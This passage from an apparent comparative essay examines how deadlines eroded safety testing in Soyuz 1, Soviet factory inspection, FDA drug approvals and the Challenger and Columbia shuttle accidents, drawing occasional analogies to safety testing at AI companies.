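By early 1967 no cosmonaut had flown for two years, while the Americans had flown ten Gemini missions. Vasily Mishin, who had taken over the design bureau after Korolev's death, planned an ambitious two-ship mission in response. Vladimir Komarov would go up alone in Soyuz 1, three men would follow in a second ship a day later, and two of them would spacewalk to Komarov's ship.

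The new spacecraft was not ready for this. Asif Siddiqi, a historian of Soviet spaceflight, describes its three uncrewed tests in *Fifty years later*, published in The Space Review. The first spacecraft could not point itself correctly for its return and was destroyed. The second never left the ground, and an explosion wrecked the launch pad. Recovery teams found the third at the bottom of a lake with a hole in its heat shield.

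Mishin then asked the organisations that had built the spacecraft's systems whether theirs were ready for a crew. Most recommended going straight to a crewed flight. Each supplier was vouching for its own part, and one that asked for more time would have delayed everyone else. The Space Review reports that three senior men objected at different stages and were outvoted at various meetings. They were Ivan Prudnikov, a designer who thought the strengthened heat shield needed more testing, and two generals from the R-16 and Soyuz launch pads. The generals were Mrykin, who had taken Yangel away for a cigarette in 1960, and Kirillov, who only a few months earlier had wanted to save time by leaving the propellant aboard.

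General Nikolai Kamanin, who ran cosmonaut training, told a government commission on 25 March that he had full confidence in the flight. He had also told Warsaw Radio that the Soviet Union was not bound to any date, and that needless haste had killed three American astronauts in the Apollo 1 fire that January. On 15 April, eight days before the launch, he wrote in his diary that he was "not fully confident" that the whole programme would succeed, but saw "no sufficiently weighty grounds to object."

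Kamanin's diary entry shows that the burden of proof had shifted to those who wanted to delay the launch. He did not consider three failed tests reason enough to wait, because he was looking for a specific fault that would justify stopping. Barkett and colleagues describe the same shift at AI companies.

### The holiday and the 203 faults

In the popular version of the Soyuz 1 story, engineers reported 203 design faults to the party leadership, which overruled them to mark Lenin's birthday on 22 April. This version comes from Venyamin Russayev, a former KGB officer. BBVA OpenMind's *The Hero of Soyuz 1 Between Myth and Reality* traces the legends about the flight to *Starman*, a biography of the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin.

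The timetable suggests that officials were not aiming to launch on Lenin's birthday, 22 April. The Space Review reports that the State Commission met on 14 April, assumed eight days of preparation and tentatively set the launch for 24 or 25 April, two or three days after the birthday. On 20 April it settled on 23 April.

May Day is a better candidate. In NASA's *Challenge to Apollo*, Siddiqi writes that "there is reason to believe" the flight was timed to coincide roughly with the holiday. He is less cautious at the end of his later article, where he lists the approach of May Day and of the Revolution's fiftieth anniversary among the causes of the accident. Komarov dedicated his flight to the fiftieth anniversary, but that was more than six months away, and the dedication doesn't show that the anniversary set a deadline for the flight.

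Smithsonian magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* describes another possible deadline, a meeting of communist leaders at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia. Some Russian authors say that Dmitry Ustinov, the party official in charge of the rocket industry, pressed Mishin to fly on the eve of the meeting. It opened on 24 April, which fits the final launch date better than the other proposed deadlines do. But the claim comes from later accounts, and Ustinov sounded anxious about the flight when Mishin telephoned him on 14 April.

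Mishin said in 1990 that he had never worked "without being hurried or pressured from above." But he denied that deadlines had led his deputies into mistakes, and said that none of them would have approved the flight without being certain of his own system. By then he could easily have blamed the Communist Party, so his denial deserves some weight, though it also protected his colleagues. Mishin's notes suggest that Komarov, too, wanted to move on to crewed flights as soon as possible. Sources clearly document pressure to fly that spring, but not a fixed holiday deadline.

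The number of faults is also uncertain. At the meeting on 14 April, technical managers reported at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft, including problems with telemetry, communications and steering. That is half of Russayev's figure of 203 design faults, and it covers both ships. An anomaly can also be as minor as a loose connection that someone repairs the same afternoon, whereas "design faults" suggests known reasons not to fly. Even so, 101 anomalies was a serious number nine days before a launch and after three failed tests.

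### The fault that nobody had looked for

When Soyuz 1 reached orbit, its left solar panel did not open, which left the ship short of power. Two of its orientation systems also failed. Recordings of Komarov's conversations with the ground show that he stayed calm, and he steered the ship back into the atmosphere after a little more than a day. Then his main parachute stuck in its container. The reserve parachute tangled with a smaller one that was still attached, and the capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour.

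The investigators concluded that a difference in air pressure had squeezed the container and jammed the parachute. At least four drop tests had not revealed the problem. The three uncrewed Soyuz launch attempts could not have revealed it either, because one spacecraft blew up before it re-entered the atmosphere, one never flew, and the hole in the third had let the pressure even out.

The three men who opposed the launch were right to want another test, but even they had never suspected the parachute. A fourth uncrewed flight would probably have destroyed an empty capsule and exposed the fault, since the investigators' explanation implies that the second Soyuz would have crashed too. This is the strongest argument for leaving time for tests even when nobody can point to a known danger.

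The day before Soyuz 1 launched, the chief designers told the crews that they would call off the second ship if its automatic docking system failed or if Soyuz 1's solar panels produced too little power. When one of the panels failed to open, they cancelled the second launch, giving up the spectacle that the mission was meant to provide. Two of the second ship's three cosmonauts complained of "excessive caution and indecisiveness," but the decision almost certainly saved their lives. The designers had agreed on measurable conditions before anyone knew whom a cancellation would disappoint, which is how an AI company's safety framework is supposed to work.

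People lost their jobs after the accident, which had not happened after the R-16 explosion. Fedor Tkachev, whose institute had made the parachutes, was dismissed in 1968 after two more parachutes failed in tests. Pavel Tsybin lost his post as one of Mishin's deputies, although he had not been directly involved in preparing Soyuz 1. An unofficial explanation circulated among engineers that Mishin's own factory had left the inside of the container rough and sticky, but some of the factory's workers disputed this. Ustinov directed the inquiry and Mishin was a member, so officials who had helped decide on the launch also helped determine the cause of the accident, as in 1960.

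The Soviet press announced Komarov's death and said that his parachute lines had twisted, but the details stayed secret for decades. In their absence, people told stories that he had screamed and cursed his leaders as he fell. No ground station could have heard him, because the antenna he needed was in the lines of the parachute that had not opened.

### A first human flight that waited

Soviet managers could also let a deadline pass. On 11 October 1960 the leadership approved the first human space flight for that December, to beat the American Mercury programme. Nedelin and others had proposed the schedule. The R-16 explosion two weeks later stopped work on the Vostok spacecraft for more than a fortnight.

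Two test flights then failed in December. On one, the braking engine cut out early, and an explosive charge destroyed the capsule to keep it from landing abroad, killing the two dogs aboard. On the other, the rocket's third stage failed, and the capsule landed in Siberia with its dogs alive. In January 1961 the State Commission decided that two automatic flights of the version meant for cosmonauts had to succeed before it would approve a crew. Both succeeded in March. Gagarin flew on 12 April, about four months after the original date and 23 days before the first American.

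Mishin and his superiors broke the rule of flying a fully successful automatic mission first when they launched Soyuz 1. The Soviet programme had kept that rule in 1961 despite a close race with a rival. The Vostok launch date was not tied to a holiday, so a week's delay increased the risk of coming second but did not make the flight pointless. Korolev had also insisted in writing that the usual missile practice of accepting failures could not apply to a spacecraft with a person in it.

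Other dates moved because they were impossible to meet. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the authorities graduated cadets from a military engineering school two months early and sent them to the launch site to prepare for the N1 Moon rocket's unrealistic 1967 launch date. By the summer, even the top officials at the site accepted that no launch was coming soon. A date was most dangerous when the rocket was nearly ready, because a launch was then possible and a delay looked voluntary.

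### Memoirs, diaries and coincidence

Chertok is the main witness to Nedelin's change of date. His memoirs first appeared in Russian between 1994 and 1999, more than 30 years after the explosion. Siddiqi, in *Chertok Memoirs*, calls them an important resource. Chertok warns that he is not a historian and reserves the right to make corrections. He is a better source on how the programme worked than on the motives of people on a rival's team.

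Diaries are useful because their authors write before they know how events will turn out. Gerovitch, a historian of Soviet technology, describes how Kamanin criticised an American flight around the Moon in a newspaper article called "Unjustified Risk", but asked in his diary why the Soviet Union had not done it first. Kamanin's public statements before Soyuz 1 should therefore also be treated with caution. Archives are best for names, dates and numbers, such as the list of people killed by the R-16 missile, which stayed in the Central Committee's files until the 1990s, but they are less likely to record a telephone call in which somebody asked when the missile would fly.

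None of these sources shows how often a holiday led to a dangerous launch. The two-week periods before May Day and 7 November cover 28 days, or about 8 percent of the year, so some accidents would fall in them even if holidays had no effect on launch schedules. Adding Lenin's birthday and the occasional summit would put a large share of launches near a political date.

Famous disasters make the link look even stronger, because writers look for a dramatic cause after a dramatic accident. The 1980 explosion at the Plesetsk launch site killed 48 people, but Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2012), a review of one of Chertok's volumes, traces it to the wrong kind of solder and mentions no holiday. A fair estimate of the danger would need the planned and actual dates of every Soviet launch, including the many that slipped by a week and then flew without incident, which people were least likely to write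 memoirs about.

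## Plan deadlines and inspectors in Soviet industry

Most Soviet managers had nothing to do with rockets, so famous launches are a poor guide to how they usually treated tests. An ordinary factory had a plan deadline every month, and its disputes with inspectors over faulty goods filled secret files that historians could read only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

*Voenpriemka* (Harrison and Simonov, 2000) and *Quality, experience, and monopoly* (Markevich and Harrison, 2006) use these files to study arms factories, mainly in the 1930s and 1940s. *Voenpriemka* is the Russian term for the army's acceptance of goods from industry. No other Soviet factories had such powerful inspectors, so the studies show roughly the most that inspection could achieve. The files probably overstate the trouble, since officials wrote mostly about things that had gone wrong.

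### Why 99 percent was not enough

Five-year plans set broad goals, and ministries turned them into yearly, quarterly and monthly targets for each factory. The usual target was the value of the goods produced, at prices fixed in the plan. Products also had quality specifications, but meeting them took time and materials. According to Markevich and Harrison, once the target and prices were set, a factory could best save effort by lowering quality in ways that were hard to detect at the point of sale.

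As in the weapons design bureaus, workers and managers lost their bonuses if they missed the plan even narrowly, and so did ministry officials. If a factory planned to build 100 tractors, an inspector who held back one on the last day of the month could cost everyone there a large part of their pay. Holding back the same tractor on the tenth cost them much less, because the workers still had time to repair it.

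Managers' careers also depended on the plan. The CIA's *The Soviet Quality Control Campaign* (1987) quotes a Soviet economic correspondent who said that a manager could lose his post for missing the plan but could "at worst be reproved" for poor quality. In 1934 the managers of one aircraft factory received an official penalty for poor work and, three days later, bonuses for fulfilling the 1933 plan. Joseph Berliner, an American economist who interviewed émigrés from Soviet industry, had described the same priorities in 1957, long before the archives opened.

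On paper, the law punished poor quality much more harshly. *The Product Mix* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman, 1962) reports that a decree of July 1940 made producing defective goods a crime punishable by five to eight years in prison. But a similar decree of 1933 was no longer enforced by 1939. Markevich and Harrison found only one military representative who took factory managers to court over substandard goods, and in that case party officials replaced the criminal charges with dismissal.

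### Storming

Factories stormed at the end of the month largely because they had lacked parts at the beginning. *Labor discipline and the decline of the soviet system* (Filtzer, 2010) describes how the main assembly lines at Moscow's AZLK car factory stopped for long periods almost every day, one day for lack of gearboxes and another for lack of fuel tanks or grease. Under Khrushchev, the average industrial worker was idle for 13 to 14 percent of each shift. Managers kept more workers than they needed in slack weeks, then made up the lost time with overtime and work on days off.

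Suppose a factory has 25 working days to build 100 tractors, or four a day. If a late delivery stops assembly for the first 15 days, the workers must finish ten tractors a day for the remaining ten days. Unless the inspectors get help, they can then spend only 40 percent of the usual time on each tractor. Testers also have less time when an AI model is late, but the Soviet workers had to rush assembly as well.

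Filtzer writes that a factory would have to produce "the bulk" of its monthly or quarterly plan in such a rush, which is not a precise figure. Wartime audits by the Communist Party's control commission give a better idea of how late the work ran. In 1943 and 1944, one armament factory typically needed between 5 and 20 days of the following month to finish goods it had already reported as complete.

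Some evidence suggests that inspectors became more lenient during the rush. Harrison and Simonov, citing émigré testimony, write that inspectors in civilian factories commonly relaxed their standards towards the end of the month, or passed faulty goods on the understanding that the factory would repair them later. In 1987 the Soviet press hinted at something similar, and the CIA noted that inspectors had relaxed standards most clearly in March, the last month of the quarter. This evidence concerns the inspectors' standards and does not measure how much worse the goods were.

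Nutter and colleagues argue that quality also tended to deteriorate in difficult periods. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the Stalingrad Tractor Plant had 28 percent of its DT-54 tractors rejected in the first nine months of 1956, when industry was struggling with a new five-year plan. But Nutter and colleagues quote a warning from the economist Alec Nove that the Soviet authorities used publicity selectively. A wave of complaints could mean that officials had started a campaign rather than that the goods had got worse.

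### Borrowed output and revised plans

A factory that still fell short could report goods it had not yet made, a practice known as *pripiski*. The CIA's *Validity of Soviet Economic* draws on reports from hundreds of Soviet refugees. By their account, nobody was likely to object if a director counted one percent of next month's expected output to reach this month's target. He had to subtract the same amount from next month's total, and if he kept falling behind, someone would denounce him.

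The party's auditors found much larger loans from the next month's output during the war. At an even pace, five days' work is about a sixth of a month's output, and 20 days' work is about two thirds. The refugees may have been describing a rule of thumb for quieter times. In 1944 the director of an armament factory and its military representative both signed a telegram reporting 101.5 percent of the April programme, although they knew the figure included part of May's output. Senior officials in both industry and the army had approved the arrangement, so the deadline for reporting the goods was much firmer than the deadline for finishing them.

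Targets and deadlines could also change openly. According to Markevich and Harrison, virtually everything that looked fixed in the Soviet system was negotiable in practice, including plans. After a military engineer reported a late order of gas protection equipment in 1941, the auditors obtained a new deadline but no penalty. In 1943 a tank industry official wanted the army to waive its fines for late deliveries, which he blamed on power cuts, fuel shortages and repeated changes to the factories' programmes. In the autumn of 1957 the leadership even abandoned a national plan, the sixth five-year plan, less than two years after it began.

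A Soviet plan deadline was therefore less binding than it looked, but a manager could not count on getting it revised. Asking for a revision drew attention to his factory, and his staff could still lose their bonuses while he waited for an answer. It made sense to bargain for a lower target and, in case that failed, to storm (rush production at the end of the plan period).

Officials could also meet a deadline by accepting unfinished work. At the end of 1983 they accepted unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station, although a test of its turbine was still outstanding. A reactor had to be accepted by the end of December to count towards that year's plan. Once the unit was accepted, they could postpone the test without putting the target at risk. The timing fits a year-end deadline but does not prove that officials accepted the unit because of the plan.

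### The factory's own quality department

Every factory had a department of technical control that tested its goods or took samples. Formally, nothing could leave the factory without the department's approval. In the arms industry of the 1930s, the department's inspectors reported to the ministry, although the factory paid them. In the engineering industry, they reported to the factory director.

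In February 1938 Mikhail Kaganovich, the minister for the defence industry, proposed putting the arms inspectors under factory directors as well, so that a director could no longer share the blame for bad goods with the ministry. The head of the army's engineering administration objected that directors in the engineering industry already overrode their inspectors to meet the plan. Harrison and Simonov doubt that either arrangement could have made much difference, because the ministry and the factory both wanted to meet their targets.

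Events at the Red Etna factory in 1940 support that view. A ministry official blamed the inspectors for the factory's failure to meet its plan, complaining that they were playing safe and "letting nothing through." He went through the warehouse himself, labelled goods as usable, and said the head of the quality department had been replaced by someone "sensible."

In October 1947 the heads of quality departments in armament factories described their position at a meeting in their ministry. One said that the chief engineer and director settled 99 percent of disputes in favour of production. Those present also heard about a quality chief who, before the war, had refused to pass defective goods without a written order from the director, which would have shown who was responsible. The director gave way, but sacked him two months later. Another quality chief tried to send the ministry a telegram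 about the pressure on him, but his director stopped it.

These men had a motive to blame their directors, since bad goods reflected on them too. But they were complaining to the ministry that had left the directors in charge, and they all agreed that inspectors should be free of the director's influence.

### The military representative

Soviet arms production was a monopoly, so the army could not punish a bad supplier by switching to a competitor. Army commanders asked for more control over the arms industry in 1927 but did not get it. From 1930 the army instead placed military representatives in the factories.

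Defence ministry inspectors answered only to the ministry, which also paid them. They could enter any part of a factory, day or night, and read its technical documents. If goods were substandard, the inspectors could stop accepting them and, if necessary, halt production. Embedded assessors at AI companies lack this power. Factory managers could not give the inspectors orders but could appeal to higher authority.

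By 1940 the defence ministry had 20,281 people doing acceptance work, including assistants and technicians. Harrison and Simonov guess that a typical workplace had a team of 30 to 50. At 16 factories in Yaroslavl in 1943, the average was only nine. The representatives usually had enough time, since the army considered it normal for acceptance work to fill no more than half of their day. During the war the army rejected at least three proposals to merge its inspection staffs, even though the front needed officers.

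The representatives used their power to refuse. In March 1938 they rejected a whole month's output from one factory because of badly fitted electric plugs. In 1946 and 1947 they turned back more than 40 percent of the output of two armament factories. The Tula gun factory made 3,000 carbines and 106 machine guns in the first two months of 1934, but the army took only 800 rifles and none of the machine guns. The factory had presented its carbines for acceptance 23,000 times, an average of almost eight times each. The figures do not show how often it repaired a gun before presenting it again and how often it resubmitted the gun unrepaired, hoping for a more tolerant inspector.

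The best comparison between the two kinds of inspector comes from a munitions factory that made 6.6 million shell cases in the first nine months of 1940. The factory's own inspection department scrapped 2.74 percent of them. The military representative then scrapped a further 10.5 percent, even though the department had already removed the cases it considered worst. The most likely reason for the difference is that only the department worked for people whose bonuses depended on the number of shell cases.

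### Favours, threats and appeals

Factories tried to change that by giving the representatives a bonus too. In August 1933 the secret police reported that arms factories were setting up special funds to pay them, usually according to how much output they accepted. A new statute banned such rewards in 1934, so managers offered services instead. In April 1938 Kliment Voroshilov, the defence minister, forbade his representatives to accept flats, furniture, cars or any other personal service from the factories they inspected. A third ban followed in 1939, which suggests the first two had not worked.

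Outright bribes are harder to find in the archives. Markevich and Harrison found one case, from 1936, in which a factory director with an urgent order of aerial munitions for Spain offered the military representative cash to lower the standard. The representative reported him, and the director lost his job and his party membership and faced the courts. The lack of other cases may mean that other representatives were equally honest or that their superiors tolerated bribes. Some of the relevant files are also still secret.

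Managers could also bypass a representative by appealing to senior officials. In March 1938 Kaganovich asked Voroshilov to accept 200 unfinished aircraft. The next month, a workshop chief at an aircraft factory wrote to Nikolai Ezhov, the head of the secret police, and accused a representative named Mikhailov of sabotage for scrapping usable parts. Kaganovich's ministry held its own inquiry, supported the charge, and added that Mikhailov had links with arrested "enemies of the people". At the height of Stalin's purges, such an accusation could lead to execution. The archives do not show what happened to Mikhailov.

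### When refusal held

Appeals did not always succeed. In 1946 the director of factory no. 188 complained that military representatives were making him destroy good products. Officials from the army, the armament ministry and the state control ministry reviewed the case at length, found that all the rejected goods were substandard, and ordered the factory to destroy them. A representative was in a strong position when he could point to a definite fault and his superiors were able to wait for a replacement.

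In wartime, representatives could not wait for tanks without defects. Only 7 percent of the tanks that the representative accepted from factory no. 183 in 1942 were defect-free, and the average tank had 3.6 defects. The factory had just been assembled from plants evacuated from five cities. By 1945, the defect-free share had risen to 49 percent. Representatives sent many tanks back for repair and retested them, but they eventually accepted 99 percent of the tanks that the industry supplied in July 1943.

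A tank with a minor fault was probably more use to the army than no tank. But technical faults accounted for 12 percent of Soviet tank losses during the war, though inspectors could not have caught all of those faults at the factory.

Military representatives were much less strict about dates. Their duties included reporting late deliveries, but they reported only two of the cases of *pripiski* that Markevich and Harrison found in the auditors' files. Their first duty was to ensure quality, and a factory's false report did them little harm. It could even help them, because a factory that had already secured its bonus could use the extra days to finish the goods properly.

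The army was also divided between combat officers, who wanted reliable weapons, and supply officers, who shared responsibility for obtaining enough of them. At aircraft factory no. 39 in 1939, the senior military representative accepted unfinished aircraft in return for written guarantees from the factory. The head of the air force's purchasing administration called the communists who complained "cry-babies" and threatened to dismiss them. When military units began to report accidents, the representative rejected the reports as "unverified rumours". He was independent of the factory, but he was still under pressure from an air force that wanted aircraft quickly. The R-16's State Commission had the same weakness.

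Accounts differ on whether representatives were punished for such decisions. Markevich and Harrison write that the army almost never punished them for accepting bad goods, even when people died. Harrison and Simonov cite postwar interviews that describe prison sentences for representatives who covered up defects in tank turrets and submarine parts. The first finding comes from archives of the 1930s and 1940s, so the army may have become stricter later.

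### State acceptance

Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, tried to put inspectors like the army's in civilian industry. The party's Central Committee met in November 1986 to discuss preparations, and in January 1987 the new system, called state acceptance (*gospriyemka*), began at about 1,500 enterprises. These enterprises were 3 percent of industrial facilities but accounted for a fifth of production. The inspectors were independent of the factories, and a former leader of the aircraft industry headed the scheme.

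The inspectors rejected so many products that industrial output in January and February fell below the previous year's level, although bad weather and transport problems contributed. Workers lost bonuses and had to repair rejected goods in unpaid overtime. The head of one workers' brigade wrote to his minister that average earnings had dropped by 30 percent. The Soviet press reported at least five work stoppages.

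By March, factories were evading the inspectors. One delayed quality checks until dark, when defects were harder to see. Another sent an inspector the same faulty scales four times in one day, until he passed them. In April, managers in at least four factories called workers back after the inspectors had gone home and delivered the goods immediately. Other enterprises obtained formal exemptions, including an instrument plant in Kazakhstan that was exempted for five months.

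Rejections fell by 20 percent in the second quarter. Some of the improvement was real, because factories had acquired measuring instruments and workers had started to consult the written standards. But the CIA also saw signs of a quiet compromise on quality. *Pravda* reported that a Moscow woman's new colour television went blank after an hour and a half, although it carried the state inspection stamp. The CIA relied mainly on such press reports, which cannot show how many factories evaded inspection.

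In August 1987 the agency thought the leadership was unlikely to rescind the scheme openly, and another 727 enterprises were due to join in January 1988. But according to Filtzer, strict inspection caused such widespread discontent that the government did rescind it.

Harrison and Simonov argue that the limited success of military inspection had depended on arms factories' privileged access to materials and skilled workers, and not every factory could have that privilege at once. Many of the enterprises under state acceptance bought parts from suppliers outside the scheme. Their inspectors could reject a tractor with a bad casting, but the factory still had to find a good casting before the end of the month.

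## Deadlines and safety in US drug approval, spaceflight and aviation

Soviet factories and AI companies differ in so many ways that comparing only these two cannot show which differences matter. If both cut tests short, any fixed deadline may have this effect, but if one does it more, the cause could be central planning, secrecy, state ownership or competition. American cases help because they combine these features differently. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, is a government agency without a competitor. NASA is also a government agency, but journalists and Congress can examine its failures. Boeing is a private company that competes with Airbus and needs a regulator's approval for each new aircraft.

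Another advantage of drug approvals as evidence is that regulators keep records of every one, including the many that caused no trouble, whereas accounts of Soviet launches concentrate on disasters. Researchers can therefore compare hurried decisions with unhurried ones.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the FDA, and the agency aims to decide on their applications by set dates. In 2008 it was promising to decide 90 percent of cases within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law required it to meet the deadline, but average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The FDA can also meet the deadline by rejecting a drug.

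In a 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared new drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before one of these deadlines with drugs it had approved at other times. Drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn from the market by their manufacturers for safety reasons, and more likely to later need warnings of serious danger on their labels.

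FDA staff challenged the finding in a letter to the same journal a few months later, and the original authors corrected some of their figures. Carpenter and other colleagues later found again that approvals clustered before deadlines. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) linked these approvals to higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, cite the FDA letter and a 2017 study as evidence that the original result may not be robust. Two of the letter's three authors also worked on the 2017 study.

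Safety withdrawals are rare, so reclassifying a few drugs can change the result. Difficult applications also take longer to review and are more likely to be unfinished when the deadline approaches. Approvals of riskier drugs could therefore cluster just before the deadline even if nobody hurried.

### December approvals

The timing of approvals within the year is a better test, because the time of year doesn't affect how dangerous a drug is. Cohen and colleagues studied approvals since 1980 in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. If regulators had spread their approvals evenly, about 8 percent would have fallen in December. The actual share was 15 percent in the United States and 21 percent in the other countries.

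American approvals were also 45.5 percent more common in the last ten days of a month than in the month's other ten-day periods, and approvals elsewhere were 50.5 percent more common. Approvals rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before the Lunar New Year in the Asian countries but not in the United States or Europe.

The researchers know of no regulator with an annual quota for approvals. The FDA reports its output for a financial year that ends in September, so a rush to improve those figures would come in September rather than December. They conclude that officials were finishing pending work before a natural break. The pattern resembles storming in Soviet factories, but no one at the FDA would have lost a bonus by delaying an approval until January.

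Drugs approved in December later had about 20 percent more reports of harm than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year. The researchers had data on harm only for the United States and the European Union, and the December result is statistically firm for the EU but borderline for the United States. Drugs approved at the end of a month had about 24 percent more reports in the United States, which is a statistically firm result, and about 8 percent more in the EU, which is borderline.

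Cohen and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- Popular drugs attract more reports simply because more people take them. Adjusting for the size of the American market did not remove the effect.
- Regulators might leave their hardest cases until the end of the year. But December drugs were no more novel than others and had not been under review for unusually long.
- Companies might time risky applications so that they come up in a busy month. But American drugs whose applications fell due in December did not attract more reports than others. The difference appeared only in drugs that the FDA actually approved then.

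Reports of harm also rose with the size of the rush. When December's share of the year's American approvals was nine percentage points higher, each drug approved that month attracted about 10 percent more reports. Together these results make haste the most likely explanation, although the researchers could not observe how long anyone spent on each file.

Their estimate of the additional deaths is much less certain. They start with 77 December approvals a year in the United States and the EU and about 1,200 reports per drug. A 20 percent increase would add roughly 18,500 reports, of which 7.6 percent would concern deaths, or about 1,400 a year. Other assumptions give up to 9,000. But a report of a death records only a suspicion that the drug caused it. The researchers also could not measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner. If regulators are generally too cautious, some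 haste could do more good than harm.

The officials in this case set the December date themselves and could have ignored it without a formal penalty. They could also have refused the drugs, but the researchers suggest that approvals bring more credit than refusals. Politicians and patients notice a new medicine immediately, whereas the harm may take years to appear. By then it is almost impossible to blame a particular official, because a 20 percent increase across many drugs does not show which drugs needed another month of review.

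### Challenger

NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986, and it broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets.

A rumour soon spread that the launch had a political deadline, but the evidence does not support it, just as it does not support the story linking Soyuz 1 to Lenin's birthday. President Ronald Reagan was due to give his State of the Union address that evening, and according to the rumour, NASA had planned a live link with the crew. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) questioned everyone who had played a key role in the decision to launch, and all of them swore that there had been no outside pressure. The people who would have arranged a link said that nobody had planned one.

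NASA's main difficulty was the number of flights it planned. It had presented the shuttle as a routine, economical way to reach space and had promised launches to paying customers. It flew nine missions in 1985, scheduled 15 for 1986 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. Managers held *Challenger*'s readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors found an eroded O-ring in the earlier shuttle's boosters.

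NASA planned to launch two probes towards Jupiter on separate shuttles in May 1986, and missing the planets' alignment would have meant waiting a year. The probes needed an extra rocket stage, Centaur, which used highly volatile fuel. NASA planned safety improvements for a later military version of Centaur but, because of the rush, did not approve them for the first two Centaurs. After the Challenger accident, it set aside more than $75 million to make them. The deadline came from the planets' alignment rather than from a rival or politician, but it had the same effect on safety work.

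*Challenger*'s own date was easy to move. NASA had called off a launch on 27 January because of crosswinds. That evening, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended another delay. The forecast was about −3 °C, and no shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 12 °C. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the argument from testimony:

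- George Hardy, a NASA engineering manager, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the company's advice.
- Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight. With such a rule, he said, the shuttle might have to wait until April.
- Thiokol's staff then discussed the matter among themselves for half an hour. Jerry Mason, a senior executive, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.
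- The company withdrew its objection.

Lund later testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers could not prove that the seals would fail, because seals damaged on earlier flights had still held. Kamanin had reasoned similarly before Soyuz 1.

Mulloy's objection had some basis, because the engineers had little data and one earlier flight had shown soot behind a seal in warm weather. But NASA had a limit for wind, so it could delay a launch on a windy day without an argument about who had to prove what, and it had no such limit for the temperature of the joints. The Soyuz designers cancelled their second launch in 1967 under conditions they had agreed on the day before. A similar rule for cold seals would have made it much easier to keep *Challenger* on the ground.

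Thiokol could have refused to approve the launch, since Hardy had said he would respect its advice, but it gave in within one evening. The senior officials responsible for the launch never heard about the engineers' objection. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

Before the launch, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the site, told NASA's managers that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the tested range. The inquiry took place within weeks and published the managers' names and testimony, but nobody stood trial. The prospect of a public inquiry gave McDonald a reason to speak up, but it did not make his superiors wait.

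### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 another shuttle, *Columbia*, broke up on its return to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck the shuttle's left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examined the influence of NASA's target date of 19 February 2004 for launching Node 2, a section of the International Space Station.

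The space station was late and over budget, and NASA had to show the White House and Congress that it could keep to a schedule. To save money, planners limited the shuttle to four station flights a year, and they scheduled the launch of Node 2 for 19 February 2004. The date was realistic when NASA approved it in 2001, and managers assumed they could postpone it if necessary. Employees associated the date with Sean O'Keefe, who had proposed a plan for managing the station while he worked at the White House budget office and then became NASA's head.

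By December 2002 the schedule had no spare time. Programme managers thought a launch between 19 March and 19 April was most likely, but the target stayed the same. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the target date. To save days, staff reduced some tests at the Kennedy Space Center and did more tasks in parallel, as the R-16's crew had done on the launch pad. *Columbia*'s last mission was not to the station, but managers wanted to modify the shuttle afterwards so it could help with later flights.

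In October 2002 foam from the same part of the tank had damaged a booster on another shuttle. NASA had classed every earlier known loss of foam from that part as an anomaly, which meant that someone had to resolve the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. This time managers gave the tank's engineers a less urgent assignment to find the cause. The answer was due after the next flight, and managers later moved that deadline to after *Columbia*'s flight so that the launches could stay on schedule.

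At a review that month, NASA's safety office put the chance of foam staying on that part of the tank at 99 percent. The board later calculated that foam had come off there in about 10 percent of flights. Linda Ham, a manager who attended the review and accepted the case for flying, called the reasoning "lousy" in an email while *Columbia* was in orbit.

The board wrote that the commitment to launch Node 2 on 19 February "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. Managers had been getting used to foam strikes since the first shuttle flight in 1981, long before anyone planned Node 2, so the schedule probably made an existing habit worse.

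*NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes Harold Gehman, chairman of the Columbia accident board, as saying that every manager denied there was schedule pressure, while the workers all said there was a lot. The board thought the evidence supported the workers. But both groups may have been sincere. A manager may feel no pressure because he would grant an extension if asked, while an engineer never asks because he doesn't expect to get one. The same could be true when an AI company says its tests were not rushed and its employees tell reporters that they were.

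Many people at NASA could in principle have objected to the date, but the board found that nobody wanted to be the one to say that meeting it was impossible. When a reporter asked O'Keefe whether he felt accountable for the accident, he answered, "Absolutely," according to SpaceRef's *Transcript of NASA Press Conference on the Space Shuttle Columbia* (2003). He stayed in his post for more than a year afterward.

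The board quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, who had written about *Challenger* that NASA took earlier successful flights as evidence of safety. It called the parallels "striking". Anyone at NASA could have read about the earlier accident in a bookshop or library. Outsiders could recognise the old mistake because it had been openly written about, but publication did not prevent NASA from repeating it.

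### The Boeing 737 MAX

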